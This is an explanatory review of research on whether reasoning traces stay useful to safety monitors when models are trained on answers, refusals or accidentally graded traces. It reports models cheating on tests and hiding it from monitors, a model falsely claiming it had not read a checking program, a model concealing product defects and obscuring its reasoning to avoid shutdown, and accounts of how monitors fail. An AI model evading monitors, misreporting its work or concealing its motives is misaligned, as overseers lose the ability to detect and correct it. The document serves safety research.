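Changes to the trace do not always make it less informative, and researchers at Google DeepMind have proposed a way to predict when they will. The researchers consider training with one reward on the answer and another on the text of the trace. They assume that the model starts out reasoning openly and needs the reasoning in its trace to reach its answer. Under these assumptions, the reward on the answer shapes the reasoning itself, while the reward on the trace shapes only its wording.

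The two rewards conflict if no text that scores well as a trace can describe the reasoning needed for a high-scoring answer. This happens when a model is rewarded for passing tests by cheating and penalized for writing about cheating. The rewards are orthogonal if some text can both score well as a trace and describe that reasoning. A reward for writing in capital letters is orthogonal, since the model can still describe its cheating in capitals. The rewards are aligned if text that scores well as a trace also leads to better answers, as when a grader rewards sound steps in a proof. The researchers predict that only conflicting rewards make traces less monitorable, and their experiments supported this. They also found it harder to train models on conflicting rewards, which may explain why some attempts to induce obfuscation have failed.

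Answer-only training doesn't explicitly reward the trace, but r(z) acts as a reward on it, so the same classification can apply. In the invented example, training removed candid traces regardless of what they disclosed. The bland traces that remain are accurate if the model has stopped doing what the candid ones mentioned, but they conceal that behavior if it continues.

Monitoring the trace can fail even without a conflict. Yan and Hewitt rewarded models for outputs that violated their instructions, such as answers that exceeded a word limit, and did not penalise them for disclosing this. In their traces, the models mostly kept discussing the instructions, and a monitor caught only 18% of the violations on average. Yan and Hewitt's explanation is that models reason mainly about what the prompt asks, while training teaches them to do whatever earns reward. Exceeding a word limit takes no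 planning, so the model can do it without mentioning it in the trace. A safety grader that consistently favoured something other than the written policy might likewise teach the model a habit that never appears in its trace.

### Shared information between trace and answer

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues prove in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* that a close connection between the trace and the answer is necessary, but not sufficient, for the trace to be useful to a monitor.

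Let a be the property that the monitor is looking for, such as whether a program cheats on its tests. The proof uses mutual information, written I, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. I(a;z|x) is what the trace reveals about the property to someone who already knows the request. The researchers then define the uplift, δ, as the accuracy of the best possible monitor that reads the request and the trace, minus the accuracy of the best possible monitor that reads only the request. They show that

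0 ≤ δ ≤ √( 2 I(a;z|x) )

A trace that reveals nothing about the property therefore cannot help even a perfect monitor. They also divide the information that the trace shares with the answer into two parts:

I(y;z|x) = I(a;z|x) + I(y;z|a,x)

The left side must be above zero for the trace to help at all. But all of the shared information may be in the last part, which concerns other features of the answer. For example, a trace might settle the programming language and how to organise the code but reveal nothing about whether the program will contain a backdoor (a hidden way in).

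Spillover could do damage that a general test of whether the traces predict the answers would miss. If training removes one subject from the traces, I(a;z|x) falls for that subject, but the traces may still predict most features of the answers.

Real monitors also do worse than the best possible one, and Anwar and colleagues trace the shortfall to two errors. The information gap is the monitor's failure to predict from the trace what the model will do, which would be large if the model reasoned in a private code. The elicitation error is the monitor's failure to detect the property it is monitoring for, even when it has correctly predicted what the model will do. A copy of the model used as the monitor has no information gap, because it reads the trace exactly as the original does. They expect the elicitation error to matter more for current models, which are not very good at reasoning in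 such a code.

The uplift depends on the model's weights, so training can raise it as well as lower it. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) rewarded models for traces that shared more information with their answers. They report that this restored most or all of the monitorability that three models had lost in earlier training. This method also rewards the trace, which answer-only training is meant to avoid. Because the reward covers all the shared information, it does not guarantee that monitorability improves for the property a developer cares about.

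The theorem assumes that the property depends only on the request and the answer. This assumption fits cheating on tests better than it fits some kinds of scheming, such as a model deliberately failing a test of dangerous abilities. Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) point out in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* that the wrong answers would be harmless in themselves and that the concern would be why the model gave them.

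### Refusal training and concealment

In the best-known case of obfuscation, from OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring*, the model still earned the task reward when it cheated on tests and was penalized only when it wrote about cheating.

In refusal training, a model gets a low score if it explains how to make a nerve agent and a high score if it refuses, however it reasoned. A trace that identifies the request as dangerous and plans a refusal accurately describes a high-scoring answer, so hiding that reasoning would not raise the score. Suppose that 95% of answers pass after traces like this, and 60% pass after traces that start to work out the procedure. Training will then make the second kind of trace rarer, so monitors will find fewer dangerous procedures. This makes the monitors only slightly less useful, because the model also gives dangerous answers less often.

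This weakens the inference from OpenAI's experiment to misuse safeguards. The model in that experiment hid a behaviour that still earned reward, which is poor evidence about what a model does when the behaviour no longer earns any. The same objection applies to some of the evidence for spillover. In one experiment in the July 2025 note, the researchers made a puzzle impossible to solve honestly, so the model had to read the answer from a file or tamper with the program that checked it. They then penalised the model for saying in its output that it had read the file. Reading the file still earned reward, whereas ordinary refusal training does not leave the unwanted behaviour rewarded.

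Refusal training could still produce a conflict if the grader makes mistakes. Under safe-completion training, the reward is helpfulness multiplied by safety. Suppose a dangerous answer scores 1 for helpfulness, and the safety grader misses the danger and gives it 0.9 for safety. Its reward is 0.9, higher than most refusals would get. Training then rewards harmful help as long as the harm is hard to recognise. A model that names the danger in its reasoning trace might answer more cautiously and score lower, in which case training would favour traces in which the model treats the request as innocent.

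Another conflict could arise if a developer's content policy covers the model's statements about itself. A grader can penalise an answer that expresses a wish to avoid being shut down, but its scores don't show whether the penalty has changed what the model would do or only its answers. This penalty is not a misuse safeguard, although a developer might train both at once. It resembles OpenAI's experiment much more than training a model to refuse to explain a nerve agent does, because the underlying tendency may survive while the model learns not to reveal it.

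The shared weights are a concern even without a conflict. An agent planning an unauthorised break-in would think about stolen passwords and how to evade detection, the same subjects that cyber refusals teach a model to keep out of its answers. If that habit carried over to the trace, a monitor could lose evidence of scheming even though the developer had trained only against misuse. The theory allows for this effect but does not predict its size.

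None of this applies to the supervised stage of deliberative alignment, which directly raises log p(z|x) for traces the developer has selected. A commenter on Redwood Research's review worried that training on selected traces might teach a model that its reasoning should look nice, but guessed that this mattered little if the training came before reinforcement learning.

### Load-bearing reasoning

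Even when a reward favours concealment, a model may be unable to conceal reasoning that it needs to write down. Suppose that candid traces in the invented example also contain work that helps the model solve the task, raising their average task reward by 0.4. This cancels the 0.4 that they lose in penalties, so the gradient on ℓ falls to zero. If the work raised the average task reward by more than 0.4, training would make candid traces more common.

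Korbak and colleagues made this argument from necessity about transformers. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) turns it into a measurement. The paper breaks a network's computation into simple operations on at most two numbers, and defines the network's opaque serial depth as the length of the longest chain of dependent operations between one readable token and the next. Operations that can run in parallel do not add to the depth, so summing four numbers has a depth of two, even though it takes three additions.

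The smallest Gemma 3 model analysed has a depth of at most 4,490 at its maximum text length, and the largest has at most 11,662. In a transformer with L layers, activations of width D and a text of T tokens, the depth grows in proportion to L × (log T + log D), so a longer text adds very little. In a recurrent network, which passes a hidden state from each token to the next, the depth grows in proportion to (L + T) × log D, so a long text allows a long chain of hidden reasoning. The depth has no limit if a model has a persistent memory that nobody can read.

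These figures are upper limits on what could happen inside the network, so they do not show which tasks a model can complete without writing anything down. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) proves limits on what a transformer can do without the content of its trace. Its experiments suggest that open reasoning models depend heavily on their traces for mathematics. When the researchers erased the trace, the models' accuracy on two sets of competition problems fell by 52 to 82 percentage points. Not all proven limits of this kind matter in practice. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) warns that one well-known limit applies only to inputs far longer than any real model could process.

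A model that has to write its reasoning down may also write it unclearly. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) proposes a version of the measure that counts an output as readable if the model first learned to produce it by imitating human text or similar material. By design, ordinary reinforcement learning, including a reward on answers, does not change this depth, even if the training makes the trace illegible in practice. Long reasoning still has to pass through the trace, but the model could replace an incriminating word with an innocent one and reason just as well. A commenter on the July 2025 note described an experiment in which a model penalised for using certain names replaced them with nicknames or filler.

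Bürger and colleagues raise a more basic difficulty, which is that a model may need its trace for the task as a whole without needing it for what the monitor is looking for. They were replying to Emmons and colleagues, who argued in 2025 that monitoring works when the model needs the trace to reach its answer and fails when the trace merely justifies an answer the model has already reached. Bürger and colleagues tested their objection with difficult medical diagnoses, keeping only cases in which the model had less than a 1% chance of answering correctly without a trace.

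One study compared how often the model gave the correct diagnosis with and without a fact about the patient. If it was right 50% of the time with the fact and 40% without it, for example, the fact must have influenced at least a fifth of the correct answers. By this method, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct answers, and one clinical attribute influenced at least 24%. The model almost never mentioned either influence in its traces. It needed its trace to work through the case, but apparently it could take the patient's sex into account without writing about it.

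Bürger and colleagues expect monitoring to become reliable when the monitored property itself requires many consecutive steps of reasoning, provided that nobody has trained the trace directly, the trace is legible, and the model has little control over what it writes there. OpenAI's tests of Astra give some reason to doubt the last condition. If the conditions hold, a model that planned a long sabotage would probably have to write much of the plan in its trace, but a model that was slightly too lenient when it reviewed another model's code might need to write nothing. If a model has so far stated its motive in a sentence it did not need for the task, even a weak penalty could remove that sentence, because leaving it out does not lower the task reward.

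## Controlled training experiments

In a controlled experiment, researchers choose what the grader reads and can check separately whether the model misbehaved, so they can distinguish a model that has stopped cheating from one that still cheats but no longer writes about it. OpenAI's March 2025 study, *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, is the usual comparison case. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues measured how much reading the trace helps a monitor, then made a monitor's verdict part of the reward.

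### A trace monitor as observer and as grader

The measurement came from the real training run in which an OpenAI model from the same family as o1 and o3-mini discovered two widespread ways of cheating on unit tests. One cheat ended the program before all the tests had run. The other raised an error that makes testing software skip a test. Both leave recognisable text in the code, so the researchers could search for the cheats afterwards and count how many a GPT-4o monitor had caught.

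A monitor that saw only the model's actions and outputs caught 60% of the cheating, while one that also saw the trace caught 95%. Most of the difference came from the early-exit cheat, which they caught 40% and 93% of the time, respectively. Precision was slightly lower with the trace, as 77% of that monitor's flags matched one of the two known cheats, compared with 81% for the monitor without it. Some of the remaining flags may also have been correct, since the monitors were meant to detect any kind of cheating.

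For the second experiment, Baker and colleagues trained a less advanced model in similar environments. The model could edit the tests, although the prompt told it not to. A solution counted as cheating if it passed every test with the model's edits in place but failed once the researchers undid them. This time the GPT-4o monitor read only the trace. When the reward depended on the tests alone, the model cheated increasingly during training, and the monitor's recall (the share of cheats it caught) rose to nearly 100%. The monitor was unchanged, and its recall rose because the model had become more open about what it was doing.

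The researchers then withheld the reward from any solution whose trace triggered the monitor. The resulting model wrote more genuine solutions and cheated less than the first model. But it still cheated at a significant rate, and the monitor's recall fell to nearly zero. In a typical trace, the model considered a few approaches and named some files it wanted to check. It then edited a test to make it always pass.

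The cheat was simple enough to carry out without planning, and a monitor that also read the model's actions would have seen the edited test. Baker and colleagues expect more complicated cheats to be harder to hide.

The researchers also used the monitor as a filter, which is closer to how a deployed safeguard works. The model produced up to 32 solutions to a task, and the researchers kept the first one the monitor accepted. Early in training, the model trained against the monitor produced more genuine solutions than the filtered baseline model and cheated no more often. About a quarter of the way through, cheating among its accepted solutions began to rise quickly, while the baseline's stayed at its earlier low rate. The filter kept working on the baseline because its training had not taught it to evade the monitor. However, filtering took extra computing power, and midway through training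 the baseline often failed to produce any acceptable solution in 32 attempts.

Baker and colleagues suspected that training answers to follow usage policies might also affect the trace, because the same weights produce both, but they did not test this.

### Penalties on the answer alone

*Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT*, a July 2025 note, tested on a small scale whether training on the answer alone can obfuscate the reasoning trace. Qwen3-4B was trained on text puzzles with a reward for solving the puzzle and a penalty for certain content in the answer, and no grader read the trace.

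In the single-turn task, the model reads descriptions of several objects, such as a shiny metal cube, and learns which of them activate a detector. It must then say whether a new object would activate it and briefly explain why. The researchers penalised the word "detector" in the answer. In some runs the word also disappeared completely from the trace, though results varied. This is clear evidence of spillover, but a monitor loses very little information, because the model can reason just as openly about which objects "set it off".

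The stakes were higher in the terminal task. The model had to find the largest island in a grid of numbers and submit its answer to a checking program, which the researchers had altered so that the honest answer always failed. The model could pass only by tampering with the program or by reading the expected answer from a variable inside it, GROUND_TRUTH. When the researchers penalised the phrase "ground truth" in the output, the model almost never wrote it in the trace either, but it still read the variable and its pass rate did not fall.

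A model can avoid one phrase without hiding much, so the researchers replaced the word penalty with a judge. GPT-4.1-mini read the model's explanation of each command, but not the command or the trace, and decided whether the explanation mentioned reading the checking program. During training, the model mentioned this less in both its explanations and its traces. In most attempts, it read the program and claimed in the same turn that it could not. Models trained without the penalty did not do this.

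The models penalised by the judge passed 11 percentage points less often than the others. If hiding the cheat makes a model worse at the task, the task reward should discourage hiding it. A longer run gives some reason to doubt that this would be enough. The main runs with the judge lasted 10,000 episodes and ended with an average pass rate of 82.6%. One of the researchers later trained a model for 40,000 episodes, and it passed 87% of the time while the judge's penalty score for its traces fell to 0.05. The researcher was reluctant to infer much from this single run.

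The researchers also reported that they had not searched hard for these effects. The two word penalties were the first they tried. They went through several judge prompts, but only to find one that worked properly on the answers, and the first that did also produced the effect in the traces.

Using separate models to write the reasoning trace (the "mind") and the answer (the "face") gave mixed results on the detector puzzle, and the researchers claimed only "some positive evidence" for the method. A commenter suggested giving the trace and the answer separate vocabularies, which would take less compute than running two models.

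### Transfer to unfamiliar tasks

In 2026 another group of researchers tested whether a model that learned to hide cheating on some tasks would also hide it on tasks it had never trained on. They used Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, and adapted four sets of multiple-choice questions that came with leaked information. One set included incorrect scores from a grader, and another included the user's own belief about the answer. A third included a few narrow tests that a faulty program happened to pass, and in the fourth the morally wrong choice benefited the user. The researchers used the system prompt to tell the model to ignore the leaked information, but rewarded answers that used it.

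The researchers also penalised the model for revealing that it had used the leak. In some runs they applied the penalty to the trace, and in others only to a summary the model wrote after it. They trained each model on three of the sets and 800 ordinary questions, then tested it on the fourth set and on medical questions in which the user held a false and dangerous belief.

When only the summary was penalised, models still exploited leaks in the unfamiliar tasks without mentioning them in their traces. In one medical case, the user favoured essential oils for a burn. The model's trace expressed confusion about basic first aid, and the model then chose the oils. In other traces, the model digressed into the grammar of the prompt. The traces that were hardest to detect looked like normal reasoning and reached the favoured answer without mentioning the leak.

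This result matters for misuse safeguards because a habit learned in refusals could likewise transfer to a model's reasoning about its own plans. However, the strength of the effect is hard to judge. The published graphs show the clearest examples out of four runs, so they establish that the effect can occur but not how often. The researchers had also made the penalty on the summary stricter than the one on the trace, to imitate the pressure developers put on final answers.

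The leaked information had appeared between special tags during training, so the models might have learned only a rule about the tags. To check this, the researchers rewrote the unfamiliar questions so that the leak appeared in ordinary prose. The models still hid their use of it, but less strongly. For Qwen3-8B with the penalty on the trace, the effect appeared when the unfamiliar questions were about grader scores or code, but not when they were about users' beliefs. The results for questions about moral choices diverged.

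### Google DeepMind's tests and training without a penalty

In 2026, Google DeepMind researchers tested their classification of rewards on two tasks. In one, a model tracked a coin through a series of flips and reported its final state, while a monitor looked for reasoning about the coin. In the other, the model wrote code containing a backdoor, and the monitor looked for reasoning about the backdoor. For each task, the researchers paired the reward on the answer with various rewards on the trace, predicted the effect of each pair, and then trained models with those rewards. They used both ordinary reinforcement learning and an in-context version, in which the model learns from rewards shown in its prompt.

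As predicted, monitorability collapsed only when the two rewards conflicted. In the coin task, one of the conflicting rewards was a penalty on long traces, which pushed the model into abbreviations that a reader could no longer interpret with confidence. The penalty depended only on length, so a developer who just wants to cut inference costs could do the same damage.

These tests rewarded the text of the trace directly, so they do not measure spillover. Still, the classification helps explain the 2025 puzzles. A model penalized for writing "detector" can still describe its reasoning in other words. Under the judge's penalty, however, the model has to read the checking program to pass but loses reward for saying so. The 11-point drop in the pass rate also fits Google DeepMind's finding that models are harder to train on conflicting rewards.

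Yet traces can become uninformative even when training neither rewards nor penalizes disclosure. Alongside their information-theoretic proofs, Anwar and colleagues trained two 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models in three environments, each with a loophole in its reward. In one, the model had to solve difficult math problems, but the grader accepted any negative number as correct. In another, it had to translate theorems into Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs, but the grader tested only whether the result compiled, so a trivial statement would pass.

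In both environments, the monitor's accuracy dropped sharply even though the model received only the task reward. The model's traces looked like genuine work, often with correct intermediate steps, but its answers exploited the loophole. When Anwar and colleagues added a reward for satisfying the monitor, the traces became even less useful in these two environments, and also became less useful in the third, a coding task. Like Yan and Hewitt's experiments with word limits, these results suggest that hiding the trace from the grader does not protect the trace when the grader can be fooled.

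Reinforcement learning on answers can also make traces easier to monitor. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju, 2026) found that this sometimes happened in the early stages of training on tasks with checkable answers. The gains depended heavily on the training data, and came more readily when the data were diverse and included instruction-following tasks. Models that became better at reasoning did not necessarily become easier to monitor. The researchers attributed most of the gain to the models paying more attention to the prompt and giving less varied responses. The answers had not come to depend more on the traces, so it is unclear how much this kind of gain would protect against a model that had something to hide.

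### Training traces to be informative

Developers could also try to repair the trace. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar et al., October 2026) proposes a training stage whose only purpose is to make traces more informative. The stage uses no monitor, so the model has no particular monitor to learn to evade. Earlier attempts to reward a model when a monitor judged it correctly had also brought small and inconsistent gains.

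The model makes several attempts at each prompt, which gives a group of traces and answers. For an answer y that followed trace z, the reward is

r = (1/|y|) × [ log p(y|x,z) − log p̄(y|x) ]

Here |y| is the length of the answer, and p̄(y|x) is the average probability of that answer across all the traces in the group. A trace gets a high reward if it makes its own answer much more likely than the other traces would. A vague trace that could have preceded any of the answers gets a reward of about zero. The researchers cap the reward for the traces that are already most informative, so that training concentrates on the rest.

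A model could also earn this reward by developing a private code, in which an innocent phrase in the trace signals a particular answer. To discourage this, the researchers penalize the retrained model for departing from the answers the original model would give after the same trace. The penalty therefore applies if a phrase starts to signal an answer that it did not lead to before.

They tested the method on models that they had deliberately made hard to monitor. They had trained GPT-OSS-120B, an openly available OpenAI model, to write shorter traces, which lowered the traces' average rating for completeness and readability from 3.79 to 3.48 out of 4 on a set of difficult science questions. The new training recovered 56% of that loss and kept 80% of the reduction in length. On competition mathematics, it recovered only 24% of the loss, well short of the general claim that the method restores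 most or all of what a model has lost.

The other two models had learned to hide misbehaviour. One was a Qwen2.5 coding model that Anwar and colleagues had rewarded for passing visible tests and evading a monitor. The other was a version of GPT-OSS-120B that played a customer-service agent. Its training documents were invented. They first taught it to conceal product defects, then described a monitor that could get it shut down. It learned to make its reasoning about the defects harder to read, although no reward had acted on its traces.

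| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| **Coding model** | | |
| Solutions that cheated | 86.3% | 26.6% |
| Cheats the monitor caught | 1.4% | 37.4% |
| Other solutions wrongly flagged | 2.9% | 3.9% |
| Correct solutions | 11.2% | 48.6% |
| **Customer-service model** | | |
| Defects it denied | 55.6% | 24.5% |
| Denials the monitor caught | 39.5% | 93.1% |

The coding model's traces were still poor evidence after the repair, since the monitor missed nearly two-thirds of the remaining cheats. Undetected cheats fell from about 85% of all solutions to 17%, mostly because the model cheated less. When the researchers had the original model write code from the retrained model's traces, it solved 47.6% of the tasks, compared with 12% from its own traces. The training had mostly shifted the model towards traces that already led to correct code, which is a good outcome but different from making a cheating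 model admit to cheating.

In an experiment closer to misuse, Anwar and colleagues applied the method to an undamaged 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, using three public collections of harmful requests. A monitor read part of the trace and predicted whether the rest of the response would be safe. On HarmBench, one of the collections, the accuracy of a monitor based on GPT-4.1-nano rose from 60.5% to 70.2%, averaged over safe and unsafe cases. It rose by three to five points on the other two. Guessing would give 50%, so these monitors were still weak. Making the traces more informative did not make the answers less safe in this experiment, as the model gave fewer unsafe answers on two collections and about as many as before on the third.

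A model that learns to write revealing traces might also learn to control what they reveal. Anwar and colleagues tested this by giving the compressed model instructions about how to word its traces. It followed them about 9% of the time before the repair and 8% to 9% of the time after, with no meaningful change once they adjusted for trace length.

However, a model that understands the reward may be able to exploit it. In their earlier paper, Anwar and colleagues told GPT-OSS-120B that its grader favoured reasoning that made the answer predictable. The share of traces that contained the answer at least twice rose from 4% to 55%. The researchers found explicit attempts to game the grader in only about 1% of traces and thought the effect on the measured information was too small to matter. But a trace can repeat its answer without explaining where the answer came from.

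The main limitation is that the failures in these tests were artificial. Anwar and colleagues leave open whether the method would help with concealment that arises naturally in stronger agents. They also don't know whether the gains would persist through further training, which a developer would need to know before doing refusal training after the repair.

Fu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Be Monitored*, instead train models to write down what influenced them. They give the models tasks with an inserted hint, extra evidence or a reason to deceive. In one of their three methods, a copy of the model receives private instructions to describe how it responded to the insertion, and the model then learns to produce the same descriptions without the instructions. Another method rewards the model based on a judge's verdict on the trace. All three methods generally raised the models' monitorability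 scores.

Fu and colleagues also show that a common way of calculating such scores can overstate a monitor's performance. Suppose a hint raises the share of a certain answer from 30% to 60%, so the hint must have caused at least half of those answers. Suppose also that a monitor reports the hint's influence in 60% of the cases where the model gives that answer. The usual score is calculated as if the monitor's detections fell on the answers that the hint caused, which gives 100%. If as many detections as possible fall on answers that the model would have given anyway, the monitor has caught only 20% of the answers that the hint caused. The choice of calculation affected some of their own results. After one method, Qwen3.5-4B's score on a set of logic problems rose by 12 points on the usual calculation and fell by 6 on the pessimistic one.

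### Experiments with harmful requests

None of these experiments tests the safeguard that developers use. No published study seems to have trained a reasoning model to refuse harmful requests by grading only its answers, and then measured whether a monitor could still catch it cheating or scheming. Some studies do train refusals. *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (2025), for example, uses reinforcement learning to teach models to reason about safety, and reports a better balance between safety and avoiding needless refusals. It addresses the risk that a model learns the shortcut of refusing everything, which is a different problem from a model hiding its reasoning.

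The nearest evidence comes from finished models. In *Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models*, Zhou, Zare Zade and colleagues (2026) gave harmful requests to five openly available models and compared the safety of each trace with that of the answer. They counted a trace as safe if it contained nothing harmful, or if the model recognised the harm in at least one sentence and used this as a reason to refuse or change course. On StrongREJECT, the trace and answer differed in safety in 26% of cases for a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and in none for GPT-OSS-20B. On a second set of requests, the rates ranged from 6% to 22%. When the two differed, usually the trace was unsafe and the answer was safe.

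Zhou and colleagues regard this disagreement as a defect and blame training that rewards only the final answer. They found that the models' activations distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones more sharply at the start of the answer than at the start of the trace. Their remedy, SARA, also rewards the trace. The same disagreement is partly reassuring for someone who wants to monitor traces, because a model that works through a harmful plan and then refuses has not learned to clean up its reasoning to match its answers. In the drug-test example from *TRACE*, a version of Qwen3-8B with its refusals removed wrote an explicit trace, as the original had, and then answered the request.

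But the models compared here differ in many ways, and Zhou and colleagues did not vary the reward while keeping the rest of the training fixed. GPT-OSS-20B's consistency could come from spillover, or from training that taught it to reason about safety in its traces. The results also concern how a model reasons about a user's request, and a model could reason openly about the request while concealing its own aims.

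How much a safety grader affects the trace depends partly on whether the trace determines if the model refuses. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) presents evidence that it often does not. Across four open models, a simple probe on the activations at the first token of the trace predicted refusal fairly well, scoring between 0.84 and 0.95 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Passages that looked like careful thought about safety had little influence on the final response.

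*Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) concludes instead that the trace does influence whether a model refuses. To find where the decision forms, the researchers selected prompts that a model either refused or complied with depending on the trace. They cut each trace after successive sentences and had the model finish it ten times from each point. The two findings are compatible if a model decides most requests immediately and reasons through the doubtful ones.

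When a model settles a request immediately, different traces lead to nearly the same answer, so the score hardly depends on the trace, which would keep conditional spillover small. But the model also doesn't need its safety reasoning to refuse these requests, so if habits from its answers carried over to the trace, that reasoning could disappear without any loss of reward. Doubtful requests would put more pressure on the trace, because different traces would lead to different scores.

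### How far the results transfer

The spillover experiments are a poor guide to how much damage ordinary refusal training would do. In the terminal puzzle and the questions with leaked information, the model lost reward only for disclosing the unwanted behaviour, but a refusal grader penalises the harmful help itself.

The behaviour in these experiments was also easy to hide, because a model can pick the answer a user prefers, or copy a number from a file, without writing out any reasoning. These results are therefore weak evidence about misbehaviour that requires written reasoning.

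The effect of scale is harder to judge. The spillover experiments used models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, far smaller than frontier models. In two families of open models, OpenAI found that larger models were somewhat better at controlling their traces, though the effect tapered off. It also found that control declined with more post-training and longer reasoning. On that evidence, a frontier model might be no better at concealment than a small one, but GPT-6 Astra's much greater control over its traces makes the evidence less reassuring. A larger model might also keep its habits for answers and traces more separate, which would reduce spillover.

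Researchers could settle much of this with existing methods. They could take two copies of a reasoning model, train one to refuse harmful requests using a grader that sees only the answers, and put both into coding environments like those of Baker and colleagues. If a monitor reading the traces caught most of the cheating by the copy without refusal training but clearly less by the other, the refusal training would have made the trace less reliable evidence of cheating, even though it was meant only to teach refusal.

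## Records from frontier training: accidental grading and measured monitorability

Frontier developers' training records cover much larger models than the controlled experiments do. But developers change many things between one model and the next, so the records rarely isolate the effect of a single safeguard. They do show how developers have accidentally broken the rule against grading traces, and how informative the traces of successive models have been.

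### Accidental grading at Anthropic

In April 2026, Anthropic disclosed in its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview that a technical error had let the reward function see the reasoning trace in about 8% of training episodes. The same error affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and nobody noticed it for a long time. Anthropic traced it to three kinds of training environment: computer use through a graphical interface, office work, and a small set of science and engineering tasks. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* discusses the disclosure.

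Anthropic had made similar mistakes before. A separate error had exposed the reasoning traces in less than 0.01% of Opus 4.6's samples to the reward signal, mostly near the end of training. Opus 4's traces had also reached the reward signal, apparently because Anthropic had not made clear whether to avoid training against them.

Redwood argued that Anthropic could easily have caught the 8% error by having someone read 100 random examples of exactly what the reward function received. A sample of that size has about a 1 in 4,000 chance of missing an 8% error. The same check would have had at most a 1% chance of finding the smaller error. An automated test could cover many more samples by altering only the trace in each attempt and checking whether the score changes. Redwood guessed that a fairly reliable process for catching faulty environments before training would take a couple of person-weeks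 to build. It did not consider these errors typical of Anthropic's safety work, because the company's risk report relied little on the monitorability of traces.

The effect of this exposure on the models is harder to establish. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that Anthropic's interpretability tools, which examine a model's activations, indicated that in about 29% of transcripts Mythos Preview suspected it was being tested but didn't write this in its trace. Someone looking for scheming would want to know about that suspicion, but the model may never have needed to write it down, so the figure doesn't show that accidental grading removed it.

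Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood guesses that Claude models write down significantly less of their reasoning than OpenAI's models do, largely because Anthropic's training has in effect optimised their traces. He doesn't think accidental grading of the traces was the main cause. He thinks a reward on the answer also shapes the trace, because Claude models don't distinguish strongly between the two and sometimes do their thinking in the answer. He also suspects that the examples used to prepare the models for reinforcement learning contribute, since these may show a model answering without writing down reasoning it has clearly done.

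A commenter on Redwood's article wondered whether Claude's control over its trace differs between programming tasks and the three affected kinds of task. A clear difference would suggest that the exposure had some effect, although the tasks also differ in other ways.

### OpenAI's disclosure

In the same article, Redwood congratulated OpenAI on apparently keeping its traces free of this kind of pressure. In May 2026 OpenAI disclosed that it had made the same mistake. It had built a system that automatically detects trace grading and used it to scan earlier training runs. Graders had been able to read the traces in some of the reinforcement learning for recent models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.4 Instant. The affected grader scored 1.5% of GPT-5.4 Thinking's trajectories (complete attempts at a task).

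OpenAI concluded that the exposure was unlikely to have had a substantial effect. Redwood Research, which reviewed a draft of the disclosure, describes two main lines of evidence. First, OpenAI found that the scores of graders that could see the trace agreed with those of graders that could not about as often as the scores of two graders without access agreed when their prompts differed slightly. Second, OpenAI's monitorability score stayed fairly constant through the affected stages of training. OpenAI also reran the training for GPT-5.4 Instant and found the score unaffected, but it did not do this for GPT-5.4 Thinking.

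OpenAI also ran several experiments in which it deliberately put pressure on traces, and the properties it measured did not change substantially. In all but one, it applied the pressure to more samples than the accident had affected in any released model.

Redwood's reviewer wrote that this evidence removed 80% of the extra concern the news would otherwise have caused about deploying these models. The evidence makes a large, easily measured effect unlikely, though a small effect on a rare but important kind of statement would be much harder to detect.

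Redwood considers a case where the model mentions a power-seeking goal in 0.1% of the affected trajectories and the grader lowers the reward only in those. The model could learn to stop mentioning the goal without changing the rest of its traces, and the monitorability score would not change. The comparison of graders would probably miss this too. If two graders without access to the trace disagree 3% of the time because of their prompts, an extra 1% of disagreement caused by the trace would be hard to notice.

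The trajectories in this example would make up 1.5% × 0.1% of the total, or 15 in every million. (Redwood's review gives a figure ten times higher, apparently by mistake.) This could still be a lot of training. If the whole run used ten trillion tokens, as Redwood supposes it might have, these trajectories would contain about 150 million. Redwood thinks it plausible that even one or two ten-thousandths of OpenAI's training would exceed the amount in almost any research on how quickly reinforcement learning damages monitorability. The correct fraction is a tenth of that, which weakens the argument somewhat. OpenAI knows the true scale but treats it as commercially sensitive.

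OpenAI's own experiments partly answer this worry because they applied pressure to so many samples. However, they measured properties such as how confident the trace sounded. Redwood found the experiments convincing for those properties, but pointed out that rare statements about a model's motives might respond to training at a different speed. It suggested repeating the experiments with properties of that kind.

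Redwood estimated a chance of about 3% that the accident had taught these models to stop mentioning power-seeking goals or similarly worrying things. Even if it had, Redwood expected the traces to reveal most attempts at a damaging action, since a model would still have to reason about what it was doing. Developers would mainly lose early evidence of the model's motives, and might then train later models on its outputs without knowing that anything was wrong.

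How convincing the disclosure is also depends on how much the reader trusts OpenAI. Company staff told Redwood that the power-seeking example was unlikely but could not share their reasons. Redwood thought the disclosure would not persuade a reader who suspected OpenAI of choosing its evidence selectively. Redwood also asked for the average difference between the rewards given with and without access to the trace, divided by the standard deviation of the reward during training. This figure would show how much of the reward depended on seeing the trace.

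### Indirect routes to the trace

Redwood thinks other influences could plausibly matter more than OpenAI's accidental grading of reasoning traces, including spillover from rewards on the answer, which researchers have demonstrated in small models. The accidental grader scored only 1.5% of GPT-5.4 Thinking's trajectories, and its scores seem to have depended little on the traces, whereas rewards on answers apply throughout training. Redwood therefore warned activists and company staff against focusing too heavily on keeping graders away from traces.

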